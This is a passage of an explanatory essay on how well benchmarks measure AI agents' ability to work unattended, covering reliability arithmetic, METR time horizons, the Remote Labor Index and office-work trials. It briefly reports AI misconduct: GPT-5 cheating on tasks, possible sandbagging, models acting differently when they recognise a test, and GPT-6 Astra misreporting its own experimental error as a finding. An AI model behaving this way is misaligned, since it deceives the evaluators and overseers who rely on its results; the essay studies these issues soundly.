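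A model may also refuse a task or deliberately do it badly. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked GPT-5 for this before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The same review found many cases of cheating, which can let a model pass a task without completing it as intended.

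Even a legitimate pass shows only that the system can meet the test's demands. One such pass proves that the system can do the task at least sometimes, while repeated failures with one harness don't prove that it would fail with every harness. But succeeding in a simulated kitchen without interruptions, however many times, doesn't show that the agent can handle an interruption.

A failure in a simulation counts against an agent's autonomy if its cause would also be present in real work. An agent that forgets the oven in a test without timers may manage well in a real kitchen that has them, but an agent that assumes any chicken on a stove is cooked will probably make the same mistake there.

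Both results are harder to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested. It might then take more care than it would in real use, or less, because its actions have no real consequences. A text kitchen with numbered potatoes, where every failed action returns "Nothing happens", is easy to identify as artificial. A model may also have seen an old benchmark such as ALFWorld in its training data.

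Researchers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although the model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. They can also compare its scores on a plain version of a task and a more lifelike one. Different scores suggest that the presentation affects performance, but if the scores are the same, the model may have ignored the presentation or recognised both versions as tests.

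If a model recognizes that it is being tested, that is less of a problem for claims about its scheduling ability than for claims about how it behaves when nobody is watching, such as whether it skips a safety check to save time. Knowing about the test does not by itself make a model better at scheduling.

### Reliability over an eight-hour shift

Unattended work also requires much higher reliability than most benchmark scores show. Prates and Silva observed 7.85 interruptions an hour among nursing staff, which would be about 63 in an eight-hour shift. If an agent handles each one correctly with probability *p*, its chance of handling all 63 correctly is *p*⁶³.

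| Interruptions handled correctly | Average errors per shift | Chance of no error all shift |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.2 | 4% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 53% |
| 99.83% | 0.1 | 90% |

For a 90% chance of an error-free shift, the agent therefore has to handle about 99.8% of interruptions correctly, since 0.9^(1/63) ≈ 0.9983.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every interruption is equally hard and that the agent never corrects a mistake. If an agent that is right 95% of the time also noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.5% of interruptions would leave a lasting error, and the chance of a shift without one would rise from 4% to 73%.

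The result would also change if errors clustered in particular shifts. Suppose a server fault causes the agent to mishandle every interruption in one shift out of 20, and the agent makes no other errors. The agent still handles 95% of interruptions correctly on average, but 95% of its shifts are free of errors.

Errors that depend on the type of interruption do not raise the chance of a perfect shift in the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports such a pattern. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If one interruption in 20 is of a type that the agent always mishandles, and the types arrive at random, the chance of a perfect shift is still 4%.

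To show with 95% confidence that an agent handles at least 99.83% of interruptions correctly, researchers would need to test it on about 1,800 independent interruptions without an error. At the nurses' rate, that many interruptions would occur over 28 shifts. Joi-Bench-Task used 20 cases for each of its percentages on resuming a list. A simulator could produce 1,800 interruptions much more easily than a hospital could, but they would have to differ enough to count as independent.

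### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure uses tasks that are closer to paid work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI system completes half the time. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

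*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. As METR explains, a horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the result does not mean that an agent can work alone for 27 hours.

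The horizon is also much shorter at higher reliability. With an illustrative *b* = 1, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of 27/4 ≈ 7 hours and a 99% horizon of 27/99 hours, or about 16 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The curve may be particularly unreliable in that range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

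The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR designed its earlier tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified from the start, so they do not test whether an agent can handle a changed request or return to suspended work. METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so managing many jobs does not lengthen an agent's time horizon. AOS-Bench found that managing many jobs can be a serious difficulty in itself, since some agents left many tasks in a busy stream unclaimed.

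The November update includes some tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

Horizons appear to be far shorter on companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam derived the benchmark figures from scores on another index rather than from METR's measurements, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but its direction agrees with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

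### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

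The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at launch in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Changes to the harness and budget also contributed to the increase. By July the harness included a second agent that opened the files, checked them against the client's brief and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

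These results are much better evidence about real work than a score in a simulated kitchen, but the tasks leave out most of the demands of multitasking. The agent receives the brief and files at the start and works on a single project for up to 24 hours. It does not have to deal with a client who changes the brief halfway through or a second project that needs the same computer. Thinking slowly carries no penalty unless the agent runs out of time or money.

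At a 41.3% success rate, more than half of projects would be unacceptable, so a person also has to check every one. AI checking did not work well in the July tests. Automated judges ranked the agents roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

Tests on ordinary office work give similar results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their own research organisation, such as designing charts and planning experiments. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards for human staff on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2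 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer versions named in the title, and none met the standard for employees.

Performance also varies widely within a single job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs models. A manager could not tell from an average over the whole job which tasks to hand over.

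### Which occupations the benchmarks represent

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks with 1,016 US occupations. A language model matched each benchmark task to the kinds of work and skills it involves. Most of the testing concerned computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management received 1.4% of the test examples, although 88% of management work is digital. The benchmarks also largely omitted interpersonal skills.

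Only two of the benchmarks test physical work. One of them, BEHAVIOR-1K, simulates household activities and covers 39.1% of work domains, compared with 30.4% for OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use. However, a domain counts as covered if even one task matches it, and Wang and colleagues distinguish being relevant to a kind of work from being representative of it.

They also propose a measure of autonomy. If SR(*k*) is an agent's success rate on tasks with *k* steps, and *H* is the success rate that a user requires, then

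Autonomy = max {*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of two-step tasks, 82% of four-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks. For a user who requires 80%, its autonomy level is 4. This is more informative than a single average because the user can use it to decide how large a task to delegate. But the formula takes the highest level at which the agent meets the requirement, so an agent could fall short on three-step tasks, pass on six-step tasks and still receive a level of 6. This could happen in practice, since agents in tests had trouble with some of the simpler tasks that involve finding information or coordinating with people.

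The measure also omits much of what makes scheduling hard. Wang and colleagues attribute complexity to the number of steps, the dependencies between them, and uncertainty or change in the environment. They mainly count steps because the other two are hard to estimate from a written task. A six-step soup task would therefore count as equally complex whether or not the telephone rang, the stove was occupied or the customer changed the order.

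### The case for toy benchmarks

Small artificial tests let researchers vary these conditions one at a time. In Robotouille, for example, they can remove a cooking delay without changing the recipe. This would be impossible in a restaurant, and realistic tests are expensive even without such comparisons. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

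Critics object that such tests lead people to make claims about general ability. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) quotes Raji and colleagues, who call it "dangerous and deceptive" to present an AI benchmark as general purpose. Roig's alternative for companies has 19 task templates, mostly simple work with files and databases, so it would not justify a claim about general ability at work either. More realistic tests can also lead people to expect too much. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's results on software tasks while suggesting that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

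The objection is strong against a benchmark that reports one overall score under a name such as "planning" or "multitasking", but much weaker against an experiment that changes one condition and reports the effect. Gaia2's comparison, for example, supports a claim about latency, though it doesn't show that any agent could run an office.

Such findings may also stay useful for longer than the scores. A low score can go out of date within months, as the Remote Labor Index shows, and even forecasts that allow for progress can be too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest METR horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, the estimate for the best model had risen from about 5 hours to about 12, though the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

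A newer model may think faster or need fewer tokens, but its thinking will still take time on a continuous clock. A company can therefore use an old experiment to decide what to test, but it needs to rerun the test on the system it plans to use.
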